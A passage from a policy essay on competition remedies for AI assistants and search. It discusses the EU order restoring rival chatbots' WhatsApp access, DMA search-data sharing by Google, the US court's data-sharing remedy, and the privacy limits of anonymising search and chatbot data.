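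The investigation continues. Ribera (2026), the commissioner in charge of competition, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the order would end when the investigation does, or in June 2029 at the latest. Ribera said that waiting would risk letting the market tip towards one firm, as digital markets had before. The Commission had last imposed interim measures in 2019.

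Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta said it would appeal and objected that OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies would now get free a product that many European businesses pay for. The fairness objection is a good one, since a local travel agency is less able to pay than OpenAI. But the order restores terms that Meta had offered, so it requires no new investment, and Ribera noted that smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke had also used the connection. A fee that covered Meta's costs would be a better permanent answer than either free access or the fee the Commission rejected. The Commission did not explain in June how it had judged that fee too high, and Chan reports that Ribera gave no details.

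The Commission's full decision, published later, rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified the ban and that the fee restored real access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The published reasoning helps other platforms work out which fees and technical justifications will fail.

The WhatsApp case is about which company receives a request first. Someone who types "find me a waterproof jacket" into WhatsApp reveals it to whichever assistant is available there. When Meta AI was the only one, all such requests went to Meta. Amazon, unlike Meta, has not withdrawn access, because it never opened its shop to outside agents. A competition authority would therefore find it harder to apply the same reasoning to Amazon, which is one argument for a statute like Warner's.

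### Sharing the data that requests leave behind

A search engine uses its users' clicks to improve its results. If most people who search for "waterproof jacket" click the fourth result, the engine can move that result up. A rival with a tenth of the users takes about ten times as long to collect the same evidence, and for unusual searches it may never collect enough.

Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law regulating the largest online platforms, is meant to reduce this advantage. It applies to search engines that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, in practice only Google. Google must give rival search engines data on rankings, searches, clicks and views for both free and paid results, on fair and non-discriminatory terms. It must first anonymise any personal data.

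Anonymising search data can remove most of its value to rivals. Google's original offer included only searches that at least 30 signed-in users had made over 13 months. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, complained that this left out about 99% of distinct searches. Rivals can already answer common searches fairly well, so they most need the rare ones. Rare searches are also the most likely to identify someone. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with the users' names replaced by numbers, and reporters identified one user from her searches.

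Whether AI companies can get this data depends partly on what counts as a search engine. EU law defines one as a service that searches websites on any subject and returns results "in any format". A chatbot that searches the web seems to fit, while one that answers only from its training does not. In January 2026 the Commission opened a proceeding, with a six-month timetable, to specify what Google must share, how it must anonymise the data, and whether AI chatbot providers qualify for access.

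A US court has ordered narrower access. After finding in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, Judge Amit Mehta ordered it in September 2025 to share parts of its search index and some data on how users interact with results, but not its advertising data. Only "qualified competitors" can receive the data. They must meet security standards, accept audits and show that they plan to compete in search. AI companies can apply if they compete with search engines or intend to. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the judge to suspend the data sharing during the appeal, arguing that it could not take back trade secrets once rivals had them. The Justice Department filed its own appeal the following month.

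Google's argument about trade secrets is stronger than a general complaint about lost incentives, because rivals will already have learned from the data if an appeals court reverses the decision in two years. But waiting two years could also leave rivals too far behind to catch up, which is Ribera's argument about WhatsApp. A court could reduce both risks by having Google release samples first, or by letting rivals run their programs on Google's computers and take away only the results.

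Large AI companies may gain the most from these remedies, although they hold huge collections of requests themselves. Neither Article 6(11) nor the US order makes a recipient share its own users' requests in return. A small search engine would compete against an AI company that has both Google's data and its own.

Extending the duty to AI companies' own data would be harder than it was for search. Thirty people might type "waterproof jacket", but almost nobody types the same three paragraphs about their father's birthday, his bad hearing and what they can afford. A rule that released only identical requests would therefore release almost nothing. Releasing edited conversations would expose people, since Alavi and Nozari could still estimate a shopper's maximum price after removing the obvious references to money. AI companies can also object that, if the shared data included their models'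 answers, a rival could train a cheaper model to imitate them. This objection applies less to Google's search data.

Sharing totals, like the summary of demand suggested earlier for Amazon's marketplace sellers, would avoid both problems. Each quarter a Provider could release the number of requests for each type of product, the price ranges people asked for and the share of requests that ended in a purchase, leaving out small groups. This would mostly help sellers and do little for competition between AI companies, because the totals would not let a rival build an equally good assistant.

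A company that shares search data should publish the terms, the price, the list of data fields, the anonymisation method and the proportion of searches that method removes. That proportion would have let regulators judge Google's offer without relying on DuckDuckGo's estimate. The names of the firms that receive the data should also be public, while their security audits should go to the regulator.

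Any wider duty to share data would also have to be compatible with the duty of loyalty to users. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act bans secondary commercial uses of a user's data, even with consent. It defines user data as anything reasonably linkable to a specific person, so a Provider could release totals that can't reasonably be linked to anyone, but not conversations with the names removed.
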